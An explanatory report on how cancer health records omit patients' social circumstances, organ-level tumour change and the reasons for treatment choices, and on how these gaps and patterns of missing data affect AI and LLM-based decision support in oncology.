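# What Cancer Records Leave Out: Social Circumstances, Tumour Change and Reasons for Treatment, and the Effect on AI Decision Support

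## How a cancer record is made and what AI reads from it

An electronic health record is the digital file that a hospital or practice keeps on a patient. In cancer care it can run to hundreds of pages, with contents such as diagnosis codes, blood results, chemotherapy orders, scan reports, clinic notes and letters from other hospitals. Clinicians use it to treat patients, and a growing range of software uses it too. AI decision support is software that uses a patient's data to suggest a diagnosis, a prognosis or a treatment to a clinician. Much of the recent software runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text that can therefore process notes and letters as well as numbers.

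AI decision-support software can use only what somebody recorded. Cancer records often omit, or cover in only a word or two, three kinds of fact that matter greatly in treatment: how the patient lives, how the tumour is changing in each organ, and why the clinicians chose one treatment over another. These gaps result mostly from how records are made.

### Who writes in the record, and for whom

At a 2022 workshop, Mia Levy, chief medical officer of the genomic testing company Foundation Medicine, described the electronic record as "hundreds of systems that are integrated together". In her account, published in the National Academies' *Innovation in Electronic Health Records for Oncology Care, Research, and Surveillance* (2023), billing and scheduling came first, followed by clinical notes modelled on the paper chart and then safety checks such as barcodes on drugs. Radiology, laboratory,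 chemotherapy and staging have their own subsystems, and staff and patients now also message each other through the record.

Many people enter information into these systems on an ordinary clinic day. A clerk confirms the patient's address and insurer, the laboratory files blood results, and a nurse records weight and side effects. The oncologist writes a note and signs the chemotherapy order, and a radiologist who may never meet the patient dictates a report on the scan. Later, a billing coder turns the visit into codes for the insurer. Some of these entries are for the patient's care and the handover to the next clinician, some are for payment, and some are there in case anyone questions the treatment afterwards.

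Aaron Cohen, a practising oncologist who heads oncology research at Flatiron Health, said in 2025 that clinicians document a cancer's progression "primarily for billing" and "to justify their decisions", without expecting anyone to learn from the data. *More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models* (Borfitz, 2025) reports both this remark and its consequence, that one document in a chart may contradict the next on whether the cancer has grown, or no document may mention it. Cohen was talking only about progression, and his company makes its money by turning such charts into research data. But Lawrence Shulman, an oncologist at the University of Pennsylvania, made a similar complaint about records software at the 2022 workshop. He said that vendors design records primarily for billing and compliance, and that the data an oncologist needs for a decision are often hard to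 find or missing.

Lack of time also affects what doctors write. Shulman cited a study in which physicians spent 5.5 hours working in the record for every eight hours of clinic, and said many of his colleagues finish their notes at home at night. A tired doctor who has to justify a drug to an insurer is likely to write down what the insurer needs.

Gwen Darien of the National Patient Advocate Foundation, who has survived cancer three times, told the workshop that the notes on her risk of recurrence did not match what her clinician had told her in person. She also objected to notes that call a patient noncompliant without explaining why the patient did not follow the plan. A reader of such a note cannot tell whether the patient could not get a lift to the hospital or had given up on treatment.

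### Fields, prose, faxes and images

The record holds information in several forms, and what software can do with it depends largely on the form. Structured fields hold coded values or numbers. Free text is what people write or dictate in sentences.

| Part of the record | Who produces it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Address, insurer, appointments | Registration staff | Structured fields |
| Diagnosis and procedure codes | Clinicians, billing coders | Structured fields |
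| Blood results | Laboratory | Structured fields |
| Chemotherapy orders | Oncologist, pharmacist | Structured fields |
| Cancer stage, performance status | Oncologist, sometimes a nurse | Structured field if someone fills it in, otherwise free text |
| Clinic notes, nursing notes, letters, messages | Clinicians, patients | Free text |
| Radiology and pathology reports | Radiologist, pathologist | Mostly free text |
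| The scans themselves | Imaging department | Images in a separate archive |
| Results and letters from elsewhere | Other hospitals and practices | Faxes, PDFs, scanned pages |

A program can take a haemoglobin value straight from its field, but a sentence in a letter needs interpretation, and a fax is an image that another program must first convert to text. Gallagher (2026), in *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says*, reports that faxes remain a primary way for American hospitals and practices to exchange information. Larry Bilbrey of OneOncology, who sat on that panel, estimated that unstructured feeds of this sort cause about 80% of the data quality problem. Nobody on the panel seems to have found his estimate surprising.

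Many treatment decisions depend on performance status, a clinician's score of how well a patient manages daily life. Oncologists use it to judge whether someone can tolerate chemotherapy. On the ECOG scale, named after an American cancer trials group, 0 means fully active and 5 means dead. A patient at 2 can look after herself and is up for more than half of her waking hours but cannot work, while a patient at 3 spends more than half of them in a bed or a chair. The older Karnofsky scale runs from 100 for full health down to 0. The score reflects what a patient can do but not what support she has, so a woman who shops and cooks for herself will score 0 or 1 on the ECOG scale whether or not she lives alone.

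### One decision, from the clinic to the written line

An invented patient, a woman of 71, has colon cancer with one deposit in the liver and one in the lung. She lives alone, 90 km from the hospital, and does not drive. For four months she has had chemotherapy through a portable pump, which she wears at home for a day or two in each cycle and which a nurse or trained relative then disconnects. In that time the liver deposit has grown from 30 to 42 mm and the lung deposit has shrunk from 40 to 24 mm. Because nobody at home can help with the pump, her oncologist changes her to capecitabine tablets. The body converts capecitabine into fluorouracil, the drug that such pumps usually deliver. In the note the oncologist writes only "stable disease, change to capecitabine".

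The oncologist hears about the pump, the distance and the empty house in conversation at the clinic visit, and can remember them ten minutes later without a note. Staff record only what the visit requires at this point: weight, blood results, side effects, an order for a scan and perhaps a performance status. The patient's address is in a structured field, so a program could in principle work out the 90 km, but not that she has no car.

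The scan is next. The radiologist measures both deposits, compares them with the earlier images and dictates a report in prose. The sum of the two diameters has fallen from 70 to 66 mm, which can fairly be called "stable", but the disease is not stable in either organ.

A case like hers may then go to a tumour board, the meeting of specialists that agrees a treatment recommendation. British hospitals call it a multidisciplinary team meeting. According to *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* (Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues, 2023), boards usually meet weekly and need at least the stage, the performance status and the patient's other illnesses to decide well. In most countries someone still types these into a form before the meeting. Pathology or radiology results are often missing on the day, and referral forms from other hospitals arrive incomplete.

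*Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* (Yim, Damm and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in more detail. A case goes to the tumour board when there is a new finding, the tumour grows or treatment needs to change. The responsible physician or an assistant prepares a summary, which takes from five minutes to an hour or more. The physician presents it, often reading aloud from a template or slides, and the specialists discuss the options. In the researchers' survey of 15 American and British doctors, nine said that discussing a case takes 10 to 20 minutes. Afterwards the physician tells the patient what the board advises and, in the paper's words, "may document" the discussion.

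Most of the reasoning happens in those minutes of talk. For the invented patient, a surgeon might ask whether the liver deposit could come out, and a radiologist might point out that the lung is responding. The oncologist would mention the pump. Somebody might disagree. Practical matters are as much a part of the discussion as biology. Yim and colleagues note, for example, that patients may realistically consider only clinical trials within a 50-mile drive.

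Yim and colleagues observe that patient records hold only the outcomes of these meetings, which in their examples range from a detailed plan with radiation doses to a single sentence recommending drug treatment before surgery. Recording was also inconsistent across their five collections of cases. One collection, from American boards that met remotely between 2019 and 2023, kept the case summaries but not the final recommendations. At two other centres, the researchers had to search the clinic notes for the words "tumor board" to find out whether a meeting had taken place. The invented patient's record also ends briefly, with five words from her oncologist. Those words leave out her living situation, reduce the two organs to one adjective, and mention the change of drug without the reason. Facts can go missing from a record in several distinct ways, and her case has more than one.

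### What AI takes from the record in 2026

Decision support in oncology is older than LLMs. Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, went on sale in 2015, and 23 of the 31 studies that Oehring and colleagues reviewed were about it. Several European systems of that generation required a physician to supply the facts. With MATE, a British program for breast cancer meetings, a doctor typed in the patient's data and got back a ranked list of treatments. This was slow, but someone who knew the patient handled the data before the program used it. An LLM can read the notes directly, which saves the typing but removes a point at which someone might have remembered the pump.

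Summarising patient records is one of the most common uses of AI. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) reports that a European university hospital put an LLM assistant inside its Epic record system, and 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it in five months. In the pilot, summarising, looking things up and drafting notes made up over 70% of the work. *The Daily Dose* (2026) describes a system that emails radiation oncologists each day with their schedule, a short summary of each patient and possible clinical trials. After a month, users rated it 3.89 out of 5 for usability and satisfaction, though some complained of inaccuracies and poor trial matches. The survey did not check the summaries themselves. Stanford sees 4,000 tumour board patients a year and already uses model-written summaries in its meetings, according to Microsoft, whose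 cloud service runs the model. Mayo Clinic has been slower. *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator* tests Microsoft's summary tool on past cases in a staged environment, before any clinical use.

These summaries did well on the measures used. In the study by Yim and colleagues, oncologists gave the models between 3.57 and 4.59 out of 5 across institutions. At Stanford, where they checked short case descriptions fact by fact, both systems scored above 0.9 out of 1. But the checkers worked from a reference summary and the patient's notes, so a model could score full marks on the invented patient without mentioning her home.

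The model also receives only part of the record. For two of the collections, Yim and colleagues supplied the 30 most recent notes. At the University of Washington they capped the input at 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), dropped the oldest notes first and filtered by specialty, emphasising oncology, surgery, radiology and pathology. At Essen they left out inpatient nursing notes. These limits make sense for identifying the tumour and previous treatment, but they also remove some of the notes most likely to mention that a patient has nobody at home.

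Ambient documentation software now also adds to the record by listening to the consultation and drafting the note. Johnetta Blakely of Tennessee Oncology said on a panel covered by Gallagher that she used to take charts home every day and now does so about once a quarter. She also said her notes often contain details she would once have left out. This is one doctor's impression, but it is relevant because much of what happens in a clinic visit is never written down.

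Filling in forms is a task between summarising a record and giving advice. In *Evaluation of ONCOTIMIA*, Lorenzo, Montaña-Méndez and colleagues (2026) had six LLMs complete a lung cancer tumour board form from free text, and the best got 80% of the fields right. The test used ten synthetic patient histories written by another LLM, so it is weak evidence of performance on real charts, which contain contradictions and faxed documents. The form's core fields cover smoking, earlier cancers, current medication, ECOG score, sites of disease, tumour type, molecular markers and past treatment. One field records whether the patient has refused treatment. None of the core fields covers the patient's home, travel or available help, so even a model that filled in every one correctly would pass on nothing about them.

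Prognosis is less advanced, at least at Flatiron, where Cohen described the progression data the company extracts from charts as building blocks for models that will predict whether a treatment works for a given patient. Treatment suggestions have reached a few working meetings. Microsoft's *Agentic AI in action* reports that Oxford University's oncology department has built and deployed three software agents, which summarise charts, work out the stage and draft treatment plans for a tumour board to review. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* describes a smaller trial, with 17 patients and two models that ran on the hospital's own machines. The board made its recommendations before seeing the models' advice, and substantially improved one of them after a model pointed out that a follow-up examination had not been done.

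It is hard to tell how many oncologists ask an AI what to do. For *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, Kaddu-Mulindwa, Mao and colleagues (2026) invited all 42 eligible doctors in Luxembourg to a survey in January and February 2026. All 25 who replied had used an LLM, and five had used one for clinical decision support, though respondents decided for themselves what that phrase meant and the researchers add that this use was mostly documentation. In *Knowledge and Use of Artificial Intelligence Among Oncology Faculty and Trainees*, Schadler, Klopp and colleagues (2026) found that 58% of 227 respondents at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas used AI at least several times a month in 2025, mainly to summarise research. Only four mentioned decision support or trial eligibility, but they had to write it in under "other", so the true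 number is probably higher.

Across all specialties, 28% of American physicians use AI to summarise charts and 17% use it to help with diagnosis, according to the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. Official figures may miss much AI use. In *The AI That's Already Here*, a 2025 Association of Cancer Care Centers survey of 168 American cancer care staff, 55% were using tools their organisation had never approved. Clinicians in its focus groups described using AI to summarise patient histories before appointments and to review the literature before tumour boards.

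Bilbrey expects clinical decision support to expand substantially within two to three years. In *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026) judge LLMs ready to assist in routine cases but not to decide alone, though their evidence comes from models that newer ones have since replaced. One example of the next generation is an unpublished agent that Arsela Prelaj of the national cancer institute in Milan described at a session in August 2026, covered in ASCO AI in Oncology's *ASCO Breakthrough* (2026). The agent draws on data from 3,000 patients and produces a treatment plan with key findings, guideline evidence, recommended drugs and contraindications. The speakers built the session around a 34-year-old woman with rectal cancer from Haiphong, Vietnam. Her doctors had advised her to transfer to a cancer centre in Hanoi, but she refused because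 she wanted to stay near her two young children.

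## Four ways a fact can be missing from the record

A fact about a patient can be missing from the record in four ways. Perhaps nobody asked about it or measured it. A clinician may have known it but not written it down. Somebody may have written it in a place the software does not read, such as a letter, a scanned page or another hospital's system. Or the entry may be out of date or wrong, so the field is full but the true fact is missing. The record of the invented patient with colon cancer could easily have all four gaps, and software that reads text well would help with only some of them.

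| Kind of gap | Example from the invented patient | Can better text reading close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never asked or measured | Whether a friend could drive her to hospital on pump days | No; somebody has to ask her |
| Known but not written | That she moved to tablets because nobody at home can help with the pump | No; somebody has to ask the oncologist |
| Written where the software does not read | The size of each deposit, in the radiologist's prose report | Yes, if the software receives the report |
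| Written but outdated or wrong | An ECOG score of 0 from before four months of chemotherapy | Sometimes, if a later note contradicts it |

### Blanks with nothing behind them

A Romanian lung cancer centre provides an extreme example of facts that nobody measured. *Late-Stage Presentation and Diagnostic Gaps in Romanian Lung Cancer Patients* covers 3,764 patients. Results for EGFR, ALK and PD-L1, three tumour markers that doctors use to choose drugs, were unavailable for 76% to 80% of them. The centre did not test systematically, so for many of these patients there is probably no result for a program to find in the notes. The researchers also warn that the tested patients may differ from the untested, because doctors choose whom to test.

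Smoking history was missing for 71.4% of the same patients. Doctors treating lung cancer are unlikely to have left out the question that often. Many probably asked but never entered the answer where the researchers could use it. The researchers blame the gap on fragmented, unstandardised data and the lack of a working national registry.

A record looks the same whether nobody asked a question or nobody wrote down the answer, but the remedies differ. A nurse can still ask the invented patient whether a friend could drive her. To find out why she changed to tablets, somebody has to ask her oncologist, preferably while the oncologist still remembers.

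### Facts that exist but never reach the software

Much of the information that looks missing is recorded somewhere. For *Assessing the Contribution of Scanned Outside Documents*, researchers collected the same 30 facts twice for 125 patients with advanced lung cancer at one large cancer centre, once with the scanned documents from other hospitals and once without. The data were 77.6% complete with the scans and 54.3% complete without them.

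Nearly all of the gain came from tumour marker tests, especially for patients diagnosed at another hospital. The scanned documents made no major difference to the data on performance status or on whether the cancer had progressed. A program that could read every fax would therefore have found many more gene results, but little more about how well the patients were coping. Even with the scanned documents, more than a fifth of the data was still missing.

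Information can also be lost when it moves between computer systems. Hospitals increasingly send data to other software through FHIR, a common standard that sorts health data into coded fields. If a marker result arrives as a PDF and nobody enters it as a coded value, a doctor can still read the PDF, but the exported data will not include the result. App, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the data*, tested this on ten lung cancer patients, chosen because their hospital records contained all six marker results. The FHIR export had no EGFR, KRAS or BRAF results for any of them, ALK and ROS1 results for only two, and a PD-L1 result for only one. Date of birth, sex and race came through almost perfectly.

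They then picked 20 lung cancer patients at random and found that at least 80% of the marker results in the record were again missing from the export. The hospital's own cancer registry was more complete for EGFR and ALK, which national rules required it to collect, than for optional markers. Some of the missing results were in a free-text box in the registry, where a person could find them but a query on the coded fields could not. The study covered 30 patients at one hospital and used an early version of the standard, so it cannot show how common the problem is. But it shows that a treatment recommendation could be based on a gene result being missing from the export when the oncologist has that result open in another window.

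Better reading can recover facts that are in a patient's reports but missing from the structured data. In *Bridging the data latency gap*, an automated system extracted genomic test results from 675 reports and agreed with manual review 97% of the time, compared with 91% for the traditional registry, which relies on people to copy the results out. The software took hours, whereas registry data usually take months to become available. *The ICGC ARGO data dictionary for standardizing global cancer clinical data* reports that CancerLinQ, a data platform set up by the American Society of Clinical Oncology, lacked stage and molecular data for half of its records because of a bottleneck in processing pathology reports and dictated text. A capable LLM should clear much of a backlog like that.

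A model cannot extract what the text does not contain. *Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data* analysed 38,841 Japanese hospital documents after software had removed identifying details, and about 76% of these documents had no recoverable mention of the cancer's stage. Each patient had about ten documents, so another may well have given the stage, but a model that received only the most recent few could easily miss it.

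Some gaps close with time. *Validity and timeliness of cancer diagnosis data* compared the quick, provisional cancer datasets of England and Wales with the final registries. Stage was complete for 73% of patients in the English provisional data and 43% in the Welsh, and for 100% in both final registries, though extra curation for the project may have raised the final figures. A model trained on the finished registry and then used on this month's patients would be given records with many more blanks than those it was trained on.

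### Entries that are out of date or wrong

A wrong value is harder to notice than an empty field. *Real-world evidence on data quality in precision oncology platforms* compared a hospital's tumour registry with its electronic records. Cancer stage agreed in 72.8% of cases, was missing in 10.2% and differed in 17.0%. A check for completeness would have found the missing stages but not the larger share that differed.

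An entry that was correct when recorded can become outdated. Registry staff usually collect facts around the time of diagnosis, so, as *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes* points out, registries often miss spread that doctors document later. Up to half of patients with the most common type of lung cancer eventually develop a brain metastasis, so an entry of "no distant spread" may be accurate at diagnosis but dangerously misleading months later. App and colleagues found a smaller discrepancy in one patient, who was listed as a former smoker in the hospital record and a current smoker in the registry.

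Software that reads the notes can help if a newer note corrects the old entry, but it then has to choose between two conflicting statements. Choosing the later one usually works, but it fails when a doctor has copied last year's paragraph into today's note, because the date on the note is then newer than the facts in it.

### A blank does not mean "no"

"Lives alone, no carer" records that the patient has no help, whereas an empty box for carers could mean that the patient has a devoted husband, has nobody, or was not asked because the clinic ran late. Structured data easily lose this distinction, because a list of diagnosis codes contains only what somebody chose to code. A program that turns the list into ones and zeros for a model will usually enter 0 for heart failure both when a doctor has ruled it out and when nobody has looked.

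A hospital knows that a patient has died only if somebody tells it, and patients with advanced cancer often finish their care elsewhere. Healio's *Use of EMR data alone may lead to overestimates of survival time* (2022) reports that Stanford researchers estimated survival for patients with metastatic cancer from the hospital record alone, and then from the record combined with a cancer registry. The registry contained more than twice as many deaths as the hospital record. Median survival was 58.7 months from the hospital record and 20.8 months from the combined data. Assuming that patients with no recorded death were still alive would therefore have made median survival seem almost three times as long.

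Free text can make the difference explicit, since a doctor can write "no metastases" or "denies falls", but software then has to interpret the negative correctly and identify whom the sentence is about. A French team that searched hospital notes for performance scores had to add rules for statements such as "PS is not 0" and for notes in which the score belonged to the patient's mother.

### When a blank carries information

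The four kinds of gap describe where a fact went missing. Statisticians instead ask whether patients with a missing value differ from patients without one. For performance status, let X be a patient's true score and Z everything else on record about her, such as age and stage. Let R be 1 if somebody recorded the score and 0 otherwise.

- Data are missing completely at random if every patient has the same chance of a recorded score: P(R = 1 | X, Z) = P(R = 1). A computer fault that deletes every tenth form would come close.
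- Data are missing at random if the chance depends only on facts that are on record: P(R = 1 | X, Z) = P(R = 1 | Z). An example is a hospital where doctors score more of the older patients, but score fit and frail patients of the same age equally often.
- Data are missing not at random if the chance still depends on X after accounting for Z. This happens if doctors mostly write down a score when it is bad.

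The name "missing at random" is misleading, because the gaps it describes can follow a strong pattern. The recorded data account for that pattern, so an analyst can correct for it. If older patients have a recorded score twice as often as younger ones, counting each scored younger patient twice restores the balance. When data are missing completely at random, an analyst can drop the incomplete records and lose only sample size. When data are missing not at random, no calculation on the record alone is sure to correct for the gaps, because the correction depends on the missing values. For the same reason, the recorded data cannot show whether the gaps are missing at random or not at random, so the analyst needs outside information or an assumption.

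An invented example shows how the death rate among patients with a recorded score can differ from the rate among all patients. Of 1,000 patients, half are fit and half are frail. Within a year, 10% of the fit and 40% of the frail die, for a total of 250 deaths (25%). Doctors record a score for 20% of the fit patients and 80% of the frail ones. The 500 patients with a score are then 100 fit and 400 frail, and 170 of them (34%) die. Of the 500 without a score, 80 (16%) die.

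An analyst who drops the incomplete records will report a death rate of 34% when the true rate is 25%. Filling in the missing scores from the scored patients is no better, because the analyst would assume that 400 of the unscored patients are frail, when only 100 are, and expect 170 deaths among them, more than double the real number. Dropping the incomplete records doesn't distort the relationship between score and death, however, since 10% of the fit and 40% of the frail die among the scored patients too. In this example, the model would predict risk correctly only for patients whose score it had.

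Informative missingness is the wider and more practical idea that whether a fact is recorded is itself evidence about the patient. In the example, a blank score alone lowers the estimated risk of death from 25% to 16%.

### Performance status in the Paris hospitals

Lamé, El Mejdani and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Cancer Patient Performance Status Documentation*, found the same pattern in real records. They studied 68,479 adults newly diagnosed with cancer between January 2019 and June 2021 at 15 of the public university hospitals in and around Paris. Most of the documents had no structured field for the score, so the researchers wrote a program to search the text of 649,792 reports, dated from 90 days before to a year after the first cancer code, for ECOG or Karnofsky scores. The program was more than 95% accurate on documents that people had checked by hand.

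The paper's main result is the share of patients with a score, which is given as 35% in the abstract but 41% in the table and discussion. The 41% is probably correct, since it follows from the table's count of 28,105 patients with a score. The text also gives 35% as the share of reports on cancer-coded hospital stays that contained a score, so that number may have been used in the abstract by mistake.

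The share of patients with a recorded score was 22% for skin cancer, 38% for bowel cancer and 58% for lung cancer, and it ranged from 19% at one hospital to 63% at another. Even among tumour board reports, only 18% contained a score. Hospitals that produced more cancer paperwork tended to include the score more often in their consultation reports, but not in their tumour board reports.

The patients with a score were also sicker. Within a year, 24.8% of them died, against 11.7% of those without a score and 17.1% of all patients. The researchers took dates of death from the French national registry, so these figures avoid the problem at Stanford. Suppose a team builds a model to predict one-year death and, as is common, keeps only the patients with complete records, so that the death rate in its training data is 24.8%. If the model had no other facts to tell patients apart, it would overstate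 the average risk in these hospitals by nearly half (24.8 divided by 17.1 is 1.45). For patients without a score, its estimate would be more than twice the actual death rate.

A real model would also have other facts, and stage would be the most useful. Of patients with metastases at diagnosis, 67% had a score, and the counts imply 34% for everyone else. After adjustment for age, sex, cancer type, hospital and number of documents, the odds of having a score were about 3.3 times as high for patients with metastases. If metastasis were the only influence on recording, an analyst could count each scored patient with metastases one and a half times and every other scored patient three times, and the scored patients would then resemble the whole group.

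Lamé and colleagues doubt that corrections of this kind are enough. They think the scores are probably missing not at random, because clinicians tend to mention performance status when a patient is getting worse. That is plausible, but the gap in deaths does not prove it, since some of the gap must come from recorded differences in stage and cancer type. To settle the question, someone would have to go back and score the patients whose scores are missing.

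Illness doesn't fully explain which patients had a score. Breast cancer patients, most of whom live for many years, had one almost as often as lung cancer patients, at 57%. The researchers say they can only speculate about the differences between hospitals and departments. Only some report templates had a box for the score. Some tumour boards had a secretary to take notes, and on others the doctors took them. Some departments may have made a habit of recording the score. Such habits can change, and a national audit has helped English lung cancer teams record it for 86% of patients.

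A doctor may also have judged how fit a patient was without recording a score. Lamé and colleagues suggest that the doctor may have forgotten to write it down, thought it unimportant, or written "patient in good overall condition" with no number. An LLM could turn that phrase into a rough score, but a search for digits could not. They cite an American study in which structured fields held the score for 60% of patients and a search of the free text raised this to 73%, leaving 27% without one.

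### Registries, where the missing patients did worse

American registry staff copy a fixed list of facts from each patient's medical record and enter "unknown" when they cannot find one. *Prevalence of Missing Data in the National Cancer Database* (Yang, Khera and colleagues, 2021) examined 63 of these facts for almost 4.5 million patients with lung, breast or prostate cancer. At least one fact was missing for 71.0% of the lung cancer patients, 54.7% of the breast cancer patients and 39.7% of the prostate cancer patients. In all three groups, the patients with something missing had worse survival, so analysts cannot correct for blanks by assuming that they always mean a healthier patient.

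In a more recent study, McKenzie White, Schelomo Marmor and colleagues analysed 328,030 patients diagnosed from 2018 to 2020, using SEER, a federal registry programme that covers about half of the American population. The American College of Surgeons' *Missing Patient Information in SEER Database May Create “Blind Spots” in Cancer Data* (2026) reports that the share of patients with missing data ranged from 12% for breast cancer to 19% for lung cancer. Patients with missing data died sooner in this study too.

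| Study and cancer | Survival measured at | Nothing missing | Something missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamé and colleagues, all cancers (performance status only) | 1 year | 75.2% | 88.3% |
| Yang and colleagues, lung | 2 years | 51.6% | 33.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, breast | 2 years | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, prostate | 2 years | 95.6% | 91.0% |
| American College of Surgeons, lung | 3 years | 27% | 17% |
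| American College of Surgeons, breast | 3 years | 81% | 63% |
| American College of Surgeons, colon | 3 years | 61% | 42% |
| American College of Surgeons, pancreas | 3 years | 12% | 5% |

The College's shorter summary of the same study gives 43% for the colon patients with missing data, a difference that changes nothing.

A model built only on complete records can understate or overstate risk, depending on whether patients with missing data fared worse or better than the rest. In the lung cancer data of Yang and colleagues, patients with complete records had a two-year death rate of about 48%, while the rate for all patients works out at about 61%, so such a model would understate the average risk by about a fifth. In Paris, a model built the same way would have overstated it.

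The most likely explanation is that the blanks arose in different ways. In Paris, doctors often recorded the single score because they had become worried about the patient. A registry needs dozens of facts, most of which come from a full set of tests, an operation and an orderly file, so patients who are too ill for surgery or die before their tests are finished have gaps in their records. Of the lung cancer patients with missing data, 43.4% had distant spread and 21.0% had surgery on the main tumour, compared with 24.1% and 49.7% of those with complete data. Spread does not fully explain the difference in survival, because even among patients without metastases, 51.5% of those with missing data were alive at two years, compared with 63.2% of those with complete data.

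Oddly, the lung cancer patients with missing data were more likely to have a score of 0 for other illnesses (59.2% against 53.2%). They may have had fewer other illnesses, but the score comes from the same incomplete paperwork, and some of the zeros may be blanks that were recorded as "no" before the data reached the registry.

The share of patients with missing data also varies by hospital. In the SEER study, 30% of colon cancer patients had missing data at hospitals without accreditation from the Commission on Cancer, an American standards body, against 13% at accredited ones. For lung cancer the figures were 42% and 13%. Marmor said that patients with gaps were more likely to be old, rural or poor. The invented patient, who is 71 and lives 90 km from her hospital, fits at least part of that description. The study could not show why facts were missing, but Marmor named understaffed registries,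 changes in coding, poor documentation and severe disease as possible reasons.

Marmor also warned that "AI does not fix the missing data by default". AI researchers still routinely exclude patients with incomplete records. *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients*, a 2026 test of LLMs on clinical notes from Essen, excluded 139 lung cancer patients and 66 colon cancer patients whose age, sex or stage was missing, and then anyone with no text report from before treatment. These exclusions may have had very little effect on the results. To check, the researchers could obtain dates of death for the excluded patients from an outside registry, as the Paris team did for all its patients, and compare their survival with that of the patients who stayed in.

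## Social circumstances

The invented patient switched from a pump to tablets because she lives alone, but her oncologist did not record that reason. Living alone is a social factor, meaning a circumstance of life that affects care. Other social factors include transport, money, work, language and help at home. ASCO (2024), the American oncologists' society, distinguishes broad social conditions, which need action across a whole health system, from one patient's social needs, which a clinic can help with. Treatment decisions depend mostly on the individual patient's needs.

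A short note can easily make a social factor look like a preference, or like frailty, the loss of physical reserve that makes treatment riskier. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the hospital solves the practical problem. If a nurse offered to visit and disconnect the pump, the invented patient might go back to it, which would mean the obstacle had been social. She might still choose tablets because she hated sleeping next to a pump, which is a preference. If she had become too frail for the chemotherapy, a visiting nurse would make no difference. The woman from Haiphong who refused to transfer to Hanoi is harder to classify, since she might have gone if the hospital had found room for her children.

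A neighbourhood average, such as the poverty rate of a postcode, describes the area and can miss differences between the people who live there. Next-door neighbours share a postcode, but one may have a husband and a car while the other has neither.

### How circumstances change a treatment

In the usual regimens for bowel cancer, the chemotherapy pump runs for about 46 hours every two weeks. A trained relative can disconnect it at home, or the patient can drive back to the clinic. The hypothetical patient has no trained relative and no car, so in every cycle she would need either a second 180 km round trip in somebody else's car or a nurse willing to travel to her.

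Tablets solve the problem of the pump but bring others. She has to take capecitabine twice a day, usually for two weeks out of three, and to stop taking it and ring the hospital if she gets severe diarrhoea. Because she lives alone, she would have to notice for herself if she became dehydrated and confused. Capecitabine also combines poorly with irinotecan, which oncologists often give alongside the pump, because both drugs can cause severe diarrhoea. Living alone could therefore affect the choice of a second drug as well as the first.

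Distance matters most for radiotherapy, which patients usually receive in daily sessions. If her cancer were in the rectum, she might need radiotherapy before surgery, either in 25 to 28 sessions over five weeks or more, or in five sessions over one week. At 180 km per round trip, 28 sessions would mean 5,040 km of travel and five would mean 900 km. The short course does not suit every tumour, so her doctors might have to weigh some medical benefit against more than 4,000 km of extra travel.

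Money and work can affect how long a treatment lasts. After surgery for colon cancer that has reached the lymph nodes, patients often have three or six months of chemotherapy with oxaliplatin, a drug that can leave the fingers numb. Three months is enough for many lower-risk patients. A bricklayer without sick pay might also ask for three months, because he cannot afford to miss more shifts or because he needs the feeling in his hands for work. The notes would record the same length of treatment in both cases, although the reasons differ.

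Language matters most in an emergency. A patient who develops a fever during chemotherapy may need antibiotics within an hour of arriving at hospital, but must first explain the problem to whoever answers the phone at night. If no interpreter is available, a cautious oncologist may choose a regimen less likely to cause infections, or may not mention a trial whose consent forms are only in English.

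### Why these facts go unrecorded

Cancer programmes often do not ask patients about their social circumstances. *Social Determinants of Health Screening Helps Advance Quality of Cancer Care* (Chan, Francescatti and Snyder, 2026) reports on a 2024 survey of 435 accredited American cancer programmes, of which only 37.9% routinely screened outpatients for social needs. Nearly all the programmes had social workers and patient navigators, who help patients with problems such as transport, so many employed people to solve problems that they did not systematically look for. Programmes that did screen often used their own questionnaires or ones built into their records software, which makes answers from different hospitals hard to compare.

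Many patients report social problems when asked. According to HealthDay's *Young Adult Cancer Survivors Face Higher Social Risks* (2025), 26.4% of cancer survivors in a national American survey reported at least one social risk. At a workshop covered in the National Academies' *The Health Record in Depth* (2024), Julia Adler-Milstein of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) described asking UCSF patients about their social needs and comparing their answers with their records. The patients reported far more needs than appeared in their notes and codes.

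Even when someone asks a patient about their social circumstances, the record may have no field for the answer. *The Influence of Social Determinants of Health on Treatment Delivery and Outcomes*, a 2026 review of acute leukaemia, describes social data as largely absent from clinical databases and cancer registries, which often record only marital status, occupation and type of insurance. Of these, marital status is the closest indicator of whether a patient has help at home, but it is a weak one, since a patient's husband may be in a nursing home and an unmarried patient may live with three adult children.

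Some patients have good reasons not to disclose their social circumstances. A mother may worry that admitting she cannot cope will bring a visit from child protection, and a worker may not want an employer's insurer to know about debts. *Revealing the impact of social circumstances on the selection of cancer therapy* (Sun, Zack and colleagues, 2024) examined social workers' notes at UCSF. Some notes described a husband's violence or an in-law's verbal abuse, and none of these details were in the structured data. Many American patients can now read their notes online, so a social worker who records a husband's violence has to consider whether he could use his wife's password to read the note.

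What patients tell a social worker may not reach their oncologist or decision support software. Adler-Milstein's team found social work notes for about half of the patients whose records it examined, but an oncologist with 20 minutes per patient is unlikely to open them. Software may not receive the notes either if someone filters its input by specialty, as Yim and colleagues did.

### What the codes capture

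Since October 2015, American hospitals have been able to record social problems with Z codes, the diagnosis codes Z55 to Z65. These cover circumstances including housing, work, education, money and family. Coders can assign them based on notes by nurses, social workers and case managers as well as doctors.

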